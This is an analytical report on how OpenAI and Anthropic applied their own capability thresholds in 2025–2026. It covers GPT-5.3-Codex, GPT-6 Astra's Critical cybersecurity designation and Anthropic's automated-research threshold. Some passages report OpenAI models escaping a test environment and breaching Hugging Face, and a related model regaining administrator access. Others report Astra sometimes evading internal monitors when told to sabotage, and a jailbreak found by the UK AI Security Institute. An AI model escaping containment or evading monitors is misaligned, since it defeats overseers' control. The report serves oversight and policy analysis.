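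For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, ran a two-stage monitor on all the product's traffic and set up a process for banning users who sought help with weapons. The High threshold concerns help to novices, but OpenAI also guarded against misuse by experts. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed an internal report on these measures and found them sufficient.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI met its security duties. The GPT-5.3-Codex card lists general measures such as access controls and monitoring, but does not state whether they meet the High standard. The same passage refers to the weights that "power ChatGPT agent", a product then more than six months old, so OpenAI probably reused earlier text.

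OpenAI's safeguards against misuse of GPT-5.3-Codex included a similar monitor and identity checks for people who often used its riskier functions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took about ten hours to find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. With up to 200 attempts at each request, the jailbreak worked on 78% of a set of prohibited requests. OpenAI still judged the risk low enough to release the model.

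The largest gap concerned OpenAI's own use of the model. A model with strong hacking skills might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems if it had a tendency to do so. OpenAI acknowledged that it monitored internal use only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against such risks, but it argued that no such safeguards were required. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous. The framework could be read as requiring safeguards for internal use of every model classified as High in cybersecurity, but OpenAI said it had meant only models that also had long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work independently over long periods. This reading later became the subject of a legal dispute.

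On OpenAI's reading, the provisional label did not cause the gap, because even an outright High designation would not have triggered the duty without a second finding, about autonomy. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet have evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but it also had no robust test and relied on substitutes. A duty can therefore remain inactive because the developer has not built the test that would trigger it. Seven months later, OpenAI wrote that Astra's hacking skills and ability to act autonomously did require safeguards for internal use.

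### Open findings and the standard of proof

For more than a year, neither company reached a definite finding in biology. The public loses little protection from this while the safeguards stay on, but it gets less information. Governments and biosecurity experts would learn from a firm declaration that the company believes its model can help a novice make a weapon. "We cannot rule it out" could describe a probability of 10% or 90%, and neither company gave a number in these announcements.

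Outsiders also cannot tell from the wording whether a company has honest doubts or wants to avoid a duty. The duties it accepts are better, though imperfect, evidence. OpenAI applied the demanding safeguards against misuse in biology, so it probably avoided little by leaving that finding open. With GPT-5.3-Codex it avoided a potentially burdensome duty, but through its interpretation of the framework, which would have let it avoid the duty even after a formal designation.

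OpenAI's phrase "definitive evidence" also sets a stricter standard than its framework, which requires only a holistic judgement. OpenAI did not apply that standard when it designated Astra Critical in cybersecurity. It wrote that "we believe that Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity threshold", and warned that the model's perfect score on one benchmark might be inflated because Astra may already have had information about some of the vulnerabilities. OpenAI could have judged GPT-5.3-Codex on the same basis and found either that the model met the relevant threshold or that it did not.

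## Delay between the evidence and the declaration: OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold in 2026

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, 25 days after it began to suspect that the model might be that capable. Six weeks before the designation, it had disclosed that other OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems. It has never said publicly whether the main model in that attack was also Critical.

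### Two conditions and a duty to halt

A model reaches the Critical level in OpenAI's framework if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", and can do so "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, and a hardened system is one its owners have strengthened against attack. The second is that, given "only a high level desired goal", the model can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

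The duty to "halt further development" lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, so it can end before those safeguards are built. A separate rule requires safeguards to be in place during development, and it also covers models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach the Critical level.

### The models that breached Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI treated as High, played a smaller part.

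On 25 July, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quoted three people who thought the threshold seemed to have been crossed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said it looked "awfully like" the research model had met the criteria. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, thought "a plain reading" of the framework led to the same conclusion. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if this attack was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold works. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the level. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report.

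Johnston was also unsure whether the flaws in this attack covered "all severity levels", or whether a model would have to show something worse as well, such as taking control of the core of an operating system. But that phrase appears only in the condition on exploits. The condition on whole attacks mentions neither "all severity levels" nor "many" systems, so one novel attack on a hardened target might be enough to meet it. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments". This is close to the framework's wording, although OpenAI was drawing lessons for security teams, not applying its threshold.

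OpenAI would still have had arguments against a designation. The agents got in partly with login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, so the target was arguably less hardened than it sounds. The framework also refers to what "a model" can do, whereas many agents pooled discoveries across separate tests and achieved more than any one could have alone. This second argument is fairly weak, because OpenAI later let Astra use up to 64 helper agents in the tests that supported its designation.

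OpenAI does not appear to have published a level for the research model. On 7 August it wrote that its previous models, "including GPT-5.6-Sol", were High, but it did not mention the research model. In September it called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical, so it had not publicly designated the research model as Critical before then. It may have thought that the framework did not apply. The framework covers "significant" agents used only internally if they substantially advance the frontier of capability, and the Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases. OpenAI described the research model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and said that only a few employees used it.

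For the research model itself, the missing designation probably made little practical difference, because OpenAI halted work on it anyway. OpenAI reported that it had shut down work with the model's family and locked up the weights by 23 July, though it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. With a designation, the public would mainly have learned how dangerous OpenAI thought the model was.

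The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an internal OpenAI team noticed models reaching the open internet. After another alert on 27 June, on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. These mistakes show poor detection and escalation, but there is no sign that anyone considered a designation in June and held it back. By 21 July, however, OpenAI knew about the attack.

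### Astra from suspicion to release

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI says it ran the tests over the previous few days and reached this conclusion the night before, which would mean it hardly delayed the warning. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

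OpenAI stressed that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach. But the technical report, published nearly three weeks later, disclosed that on 19 July a related model had regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems. This model came from the same family as Astra but had different later training. It relied on material that other agents had left behind, so the episode is weaker evidence of what it could do alone. OpenAI may also have reconstructed the events only later. Still, the company may have had some warning about the Astra family before the August tests.

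For the next 25 days OpenAI gave Astra precautionary treatment. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks and announces new...*, Forlini (2026) wrote on 18 August as if Astra had already met the Critical threshold, including when paraphrasing OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, described the evidence as preliminary and said that Astra "may meet" the threshold. A journalist's paraphrase is weak evidence that OpenAI had privately concluded that Astra met it.

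The evidence OpenAI eventually published was much stronger than a benchmark score. Its experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without offering ideas. According to OpenAI, Astra took 29 hours to find unknown flaws in the browser and turn them into a working attack. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke through the operating system's protections within 12 hours. OpenAI does not give dates for these tests, so outsiders cannot tell how long it had this evidence before making the designation.

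Even so, if OpenAI had wanted to avoid the declaration, it could have argued from the test results that Astra fell short, and some honest experts might have agreed. Irregular, the security company that had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own expert tests covered only a small number of systems, which may or may not amount to "many". When OpenAI announced the designation, it set out both conditions but did not say which of them Astra met.

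OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after designating it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) again described it as the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

### What OpenAI paid

OpenAI tightened its security in response to both the Astra finding and the Hugging Face breach, so it is hard to separate the burdens each one created. The table lists the main burdens and the reasons OpenAI gave for them.

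| Cost | What it affected | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause | Some training of the newest models meant for release, including Astra | Mainly the breach |
| Largest planned training run, on hold until 28 August | Apparently a future version of Astra | The breach and the growing capability of its models |
| Other paused work | Many research tasks with Astra or with cyber-related models | Stricter security requirements after the Astra finding |
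| Monitoring, at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models | Training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools | The breach; the Astra finding for the wider coverage of Astra |
| Limited access | Astra's most advanced cyber functions, at first open only to a small group of testers | Astra's Critical capability |

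The pause and the delayed run both concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense on 18 August. If the pause was over by then, it began by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra, so it cannot simply be treated as a consequence of the designation. On 1 September, OpenAI attributed the pause to the breach.

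OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no dollar total. Forlini cites outside experts who estimated that the computing power for investigating the breach, a separate expense, cost $4 million to $15 million. Testing Astra's safeguards was also expensive. One part of the automated search for ways around them took the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip.

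Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent customers from doing some legitimate defensive work. OpenAI also warned that the new monitors might interrupt harmless tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

OpenAI slowed Astra's development but did not halt it. During August, the company continued smaller-scale training and tests under stricter controls, and Forlini reported that other research and work on products for customers also continued. Whether this was consistent with the duty to "halt further development" depends on when the duty began.

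If the duty begins when OpenAI makes its determination, it began on or shortly before 1 September. By then the company considered its safeguards good enough for release, so little development was left to halt. If the duty begins when a model actually has the capability, declared or not, Astra may well have crossed the threshold by early August. Continuing to train it would then have broken the rule unless OpenAI had already specified its Critical standard. On either reading, OpenAI appears to have followed the rule for models it forecasts will become Critical, because it strengthened safeguards during development.

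OpenAI does not appear to have published a Critical standard. The 2025 framework refers to an appendix for the High standard, but leaves the Critical one for OpenAI to specify later. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but was still rewriting it on 18 August. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish the standard, so an internal version may exist.

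The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* publicly summarises the safeguards for this model, which include isolated computing environments, encryption of saved versions of the model, monitoring of its reasoning and actions, and behavioural tests it had to pass before wider internal use. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed a fuller internal report, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. But outsiders cannot tell from a list of measures how well each one must work.

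The lack of a published standard matters particularly for monitoring. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions, but that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor. When researchers instructed Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI still judged that its combined safeguards reduced the risk enough. Without a published standard, others cannot check whether a monitor with this weakness meets the level OpenAI had in mind, or whether OpenAI will hold its next Critical model to the same level.

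### Why the declaration came when it did

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, designated Astra on 1 September and released it on 3 September. By the time of the designation, the duty to halt no longer threatened OpenAI's plans. This timing fits the incentive to delay a declaration until safeguards are ready and declaring would stop less work.

However, a company interested only in saving money would probably not have announced its suspicion on 7 August. OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements while the question was still open, so it bore much of the cost before the formal declaration. It mainly put off a full halt and a firm statement about the model's capability. The wait was also short compared with the one in biology, where OpenAI left its findings provisional for more than a year.

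The case is good evidence against the claim that developers never make declarations against their own interests. OpenAI delayed work on its most advanced model and restricted the finished product. It also applied the highest level in its framework when it had some grounds to argue that the evidence fell short, and it did so 25 days after first announcing that Astra might be Critical.

But OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. The breach had already drawn attention to its models' hacking abilities. The Next Web reported in late August that 15 US states had told OpenAI to preserve documents and that Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena. Silence about Astra would therefore have been riskier than usual, and a developer under less scrutiny might have behaved differently.

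The suspicion of avoidance is stronger for the research model. OpenAI had locked it away, so designating it would have required little more work on that model. But the designation could have raised an awkward question about GPT-5.6 Sol, a product of similar scale that was already on sale and had reproduced part of the attack. OpenAI therefore had a possible motive to leave the research model's level open, though there is no direct evidence that it acted on that motive. It may have concluded that the framework did not cover the model, or that the model fell short of Critical, but it could have said so when Nolan asked.

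## Judgements close to the line: Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

OpenAI could test Astra by having it attack a browser, but Anthropic has no comparable test for its automated research threshold, because the pace of improvement from one generation of its models to the next can be enough to reach it. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that it had not reached the threshold. METR, the outside evaluator, then studied the company's private data and found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July. In November Anthropic told investors that it had reached the threshold.

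### What a doubling means

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold that Anthropic's models can meet in either of two ways. The first is being able to replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubled pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation.

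Doubling the rate of progress means making two baseline years' progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, developers in a baseline year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years multiply to an 81-fold gain, so a company that doubles its rate must achieve that, not an 18-fold gain, in one year. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity may not double progress.

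The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a company's models gain 8 points on a combined benchmark score in one year, 12 in the next and 20 in the third. The third year's pace is 2.5 times that of the first year, about 1.7 times that of the second, and twice the average of the two. Anthropic's policy uses as its baseline the fastest extended progress, over at least three generations of models, that the company has seen without significant help from AI. The current pace must also be double the rate the company would now expect without such help. If each year in the example covers enough models, the observed baseline is 12 points and the company has not doubled its pace. But if AI already contributed significantly in the second year, that year no longer counts, so the same scores give an observed baseline of 8 points and a current pace 2.5 times as fast.

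### The February survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its tests alone could no longer show this, because Opus 4.6 did too well on most of them. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

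The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven of the sixteen participants chose the lowest answer, "unlikely". Anthropic contacted the other five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

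One of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR objected that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR wrote that an accurate summary would have said that fifteen people thought the chance was below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

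METR's objection to the scale was more serious than the miscount, which concerned one answer. "Unlikely" covered any probability below 50%, so fifteen people who put the chance at 45% would have produced the same result as fifteen who put it at 1%. The survey question also referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged staff towards a low answer. Following up only with those whose answers implied more danger could have had a similar effect, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. METR also noted that progress might speed up dramatically well before full automation, for example if AI ran all the experiments while people chose the overall direction.

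METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating any dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but several of the survey's flaws made a negative finding more likely. Staff who wanted to rule out the threshold could have designed it, but so could staff who honestly expected a low answer and did not notice that their questions encouraged one.

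### Just under two in August

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered the company's models and activities up to 15 July, including "Model 2", an internal model that Anthropic did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described it as apparently more powerful than the company's best product. Anthropic found that its pace of progress had not doubled, but SiliconANGLE reported that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

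*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

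METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators, which are meant to show a change early, implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was true of the central estimate, but it would also have been true of an estimate of 1.3, which is far from the threshold.

METR found that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, which is a weaker claim than that it had probably done so. According to Zinner, METR also observed that most of the relevant researchers, both at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the company had not.

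### METR's own estimate

METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. Its staff spent eleven weeks holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, hiring and AI use. The table gives the main estimates, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

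| What METR estimated | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement for well-specified tasks, against March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

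The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and assumptions about task difficulty, which explains why other analyses give an even wider range. The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, making its later progress look faster than it was. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

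METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. The share matters because Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with what the company would expect without significant help from AI. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, other factors alone would have raised it to 1.2. The current pace is only about 1.7 times that, so Anthropic could be improving its models twice as fast as before and still fall short of its own threshold. With the same share, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the earlier rate to pass the policy's test. This calculation is rough because nobody can cleanly separate the contribution of AI from those of better staff or more computing power.

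Some people at METR interpret the evidence differently. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who had read both the assessment and Anthropic's policy and thought the company seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

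### The filings and the system card

While METR was finishing its study, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. On 26 October it submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document in which a US company describes its business and risks to investors. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 2 November, and a second amendment on 10 November. Zinner compared how the company described its research pace in each version.

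| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. |
| 2 November | It had already failed to identify one in time in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold. |
| 9 November, Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | It did not consider that this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". |
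| 10 November | It had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". |

In the last filing Anthropic also deleted its statement that it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold. It attributed the determination to its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not to observations of current ones. It did not name those future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not share, so the public cannot check the reasoning behind the determination.

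Anthropic's acknowledgement of 2 November matters because it describes a failure to notice rather than a decision to stay silent. Benchmark scores measure models that researchers have already built, so by the time the scores show that progress has sped up, the faster research has been going on for a while. The word "expect" in the policy partly solves this problem by letting the company act on a forecast before the benchmark trend confirms it.

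### What followed from the determination

Anthropic's policy now calls for the measures the company planned for automated research. Anthropic must complete ambitious projects, already launched by April 2026, to protect its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers. It must keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, and training that departs from its published principles for its models. It must test its models systematically for signs of harmful behaviour. Its internal testers must become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders in its established reward programmes combined. Anthropic must report progress on all of these measures in its Risk Reports, and at least one disinterested outside expert must review the reports.

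None of these measures requires Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. Some draw on a separate roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as public targets, not hard commitments. On 10 November the company wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

It is less clear whether the determination also triggers the company's commitments to delay development. These apply when Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has reached this conclusion about its pace of progress, but not about Mythos 5.2. It could therefore accept that it has met the threshold and still maintain that it has no highly capable model. But according to the policy, the threshold is meant to reflect the definition of such models, and "imminently" could cover the future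 models on which the determination was based. Even then, any duty to delay would depend on what Anthropic knew about its competitors, and it acknowledges that it will often know too little about them to tell whether the duty applies.

### Judging a model and judging a trend

The system card of 9 November and the filing of 10 November are compatible if the system card concerns a model and the filing concerns the company's direction. METR also tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain (METR, 2026). This supports the system card on whether the model could replace Anthropic's researchers, but leaves the question of pace open.

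Judging one model at a time could easily miss a doubling. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic assessed the risk from automated research as low, partly because the model's ability to speed up research was "in line with current trends". But if the trend is close to a doubling, a model can be in line with it and still help to take the company over the threshold.

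Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes the negative finding in the November card, citing METR's estimate from a few days earlier. His objection has some merit, because a developer that tests pace one model at a time might keep getting a negative answer while the pace doubles. However, Anthropic gave the positive answer the next day.

The distinction explains the two November statements but not the change since August, because the August report also assessed the company's overall pace.

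### Honest uncertainty

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of METR's estimates. Even with access to private data, people at METR disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, six times METR's estimate of the speedup in the company's progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, even as they improve.

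New evidence also arrived between August and November. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate for Anthropic's benchmark index from about 1.7 to 1.9. According to Brinsa, the new models' scores made a sustained speed-up a more likely explanation than a one-off jump. A company could honestly have judged that it was below the threshold in August and above it in November.

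Uncertainty about the current pace is only a partial defence of the August finding, though, because the policy already allowed Anthropic to declare based on what it expected. By then the company believed that its models had become a key factor in its faster progress. An indicator stood at 1.97, which gave it some reason to expect a doubling soon. But it thought its central estimate was probably too high, and the policy doesn't specify how likely a doubling must be before the company "expects" it, so honest people could disagree about whether a 50% chance is enough.

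### Avoidance

The motive for avoidance was weaker than it would have been under Anthropic's earlier policy. The determination required no halt, and some of the required work was already under way, so declaring probably added little burden. The company may even have benefited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as presenting AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan. An investor who accepted that plan could have seen the determination as good news. But Anthropic does not seem to have sought publicity for it, since Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page.

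Anthropic's behaviour is also evidence against a plan to hide how close it was to the threshold. It gave METR the private report that made the 1.97 calculation possible. In November it declared the threshold met based on a forecast, though it could have pointed to its finding on Mythos 5.2 and left the broader question open.

Anthropic's revision of the threshold and the timing of its determination give some grounds for suspicion. The company revised the threshold on 8 July, a week before the date that the August report covered. It explained that it would not count cases in which progress is much faster than it would be without AI but the overall pace stays constant or slows. Since Anthropic's measured pace was rising, this exclusion alone probably did not decide the August finding. The determination came five days after METR published its assessment, and during a share sale, in which misleading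 statements can bring legal liability. Outside scrutiny may have hastened the determination, but Anthropic had already written on 2 November that it might meet the threshold imminently, and no public evidence shows that it had reached a conclusion earlier and withheld it.

The evidence better supports the narrower criticism that Anthropic's public report in August made the company look further from the threshold than its private report did. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Anthropic has argued that details of its research could help other developers go faster. This may justify withholding much of the data, but it is a weaker reason for leaving out how close the estimate was to two. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review, yet it let METR publish the 1.97 figure less than three months later.

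## Changing the threshold or what it requires

Developers write the frameworks they apply to themselves, so a company that would rather not declare a threshold crossed can also change the rule. It can raise the threshold so that only a more capable model reaches it, or describe it more vaguely, which leaves more room to find that a model falls short. It can also reduce the safeguards a designation requires, or add an exception that lets it do less when a competitor does less.

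Higher or vaguer thresholds make designations rarer. Lighter duties and exceptions reduce what a developer gives up by declaring, so they may lead to more designations. Any of these changes can also be an honest improvement. The table gives an example of each, partly in paraphrase.

| Edit | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | Anthropic, 2025: a model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. | Anthropic, July 2026: models can replace the entire research staff at competitive cost, or the pace of progress doubles. |
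| Vaguer threshold | Anthropic, 2023: a model succeeds on 50% of a list of tasks related to copying itself and surviving on its own. | Anthropic, 2024: a model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. |
| Lighter duties | Anthropic, early May 2025: ASL-3 security must protect the model's weights against theft by employees. | Anthropic, 14 May 2025: the same, except for employees with access to systems that process the weights. |
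| Exception for competitors | OpenAI, 2023: no release of a model whose risk, after safeguards, is above "medium". | OpenAI, 2025: "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. |

The entry-level researcher threshold appears twice because Anthropic adopted it in 2024 and dropped it in 2026. Anthropic's 2025 policy also had a higher research threshold, for a dramatic acceleration of progress, and the company kept a version of that one in 2026.

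### Anthropic's changes before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, defined the safeguard levels ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The promise guarded against the risk that a company reaches one level without having defined the next, and then writes the rule for a model it has already built, with a launch date in view.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's current policy did not define ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision that changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that the policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise to define ASL-4 also covered "warning sign evaluations",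 tests that would show a model approaching a threshold, and that the policy still lacked them.

Anthropic had therefore kept part of the promise. It could check Claude Opus 4 against the capability thresholds and concluded that the model did not need ASL-4, but outsiders had no advance description of the tests it used.

The October 2024 revision also replaced some numerical thresholds with descriptions. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates safety frameworks, lowered its rating of Anthropic's policy partly for this reason. Anyone who sees the results can check whether a model reached a 50% success rate. It is much harder to agree on whether a model can do a junior researcher's whole job, even inside the company, as Anthropic's staff survey of February 2026 suggested. However, a score on a fixed list of tasks may be a poor measure of danger once developers know how to train for such tasks.

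Anthropic made the security change listed in the table on 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced the ASL-3 protections. Shortly after the announcement, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, pointed out the change and accused Anthropic of weakening the requirement at the last minute so that the company could meet it. Anthropic had called the change minor, but Greenblatt doubted this because the company had not disclosed how many employees had such access or explained which systems counted.

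### Version 3 and the July 2026 definitions

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026, went much further by replacing the general commitment to pause with commitments to delay that depend largely on competitors. It also dropped the entry-level researcher threshold. That same month, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had met this threshold. If the threshold had stayed, Anthropic might soon have had to declare it met.

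The August 2026 risk report then relied on the definitions of 8 July, which exclude cases where AI speeds up research but the overall pace does not rise. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved a company's pace of progress, but AI keeps it unchanged. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but the threshold is not met. The exclusion is arguably reasonable, since governments and defenders have as much time to prepare as before. But it makes the threshold harder to reach, because a company could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research without triggering it.

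### OpenAI's 2025 revision

OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Under the new version, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking steps to reduce the danger, and a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

The change for high-risk models was smaller than this suggests, because the old framework scored models after OpenAI had added safeguards. A model with dangerous abilities could already be released if safeguards brought its score down to medium. OpenAI planned to determine that score by testing the model again for the same abilities with the safeguards in place. An early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, considers that method totally inadequate, because a model with safeguards may refuse a tester's plain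 question but still answer a user who uses a jailbreak.

The 2025 version instead requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The critique objects that this requirement would suit any dangerous capability, so it doesn't specify how strong the safeguards for a particular level must be. OpenAI's earlier rule was measurable but measured the wrong thing. The new rule is more sensible, but outsiders can hardly check whether OpenAI has met it.

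OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions on the exception for competitors. The company would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, satisfy itself that the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The critique expresses doubt that OpenAI would keep the last promise but supports the clause, partly because it could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. Without such a clause, a company that wants to match a laxer rival has to break its policy or pretend that its safeguards are good enough.

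OpenAI does not appear to have announced that it has used the exception. It added safeguards when it designated Astra.

Other edits drew less attention. The 2023 framework promised that "qualified, independent third-parties" would audit OpenAI's evaluations. The 2025 version provides for outside review only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it, which the critique calls "weaker but more honest", because OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise. OpenAI had also promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse, that is, given extra training to bring out a dangerous skill, and the critique reports that it ignored this promise too. Deleting a broken promise makes the document more accurate, but it also lets the company avoid any consequences for breaking it.

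### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" its framework, eleven days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. The revision would combine the company's safeguards for monitoring, alignment and security, and apply them across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* linked the rewrite to models approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds.

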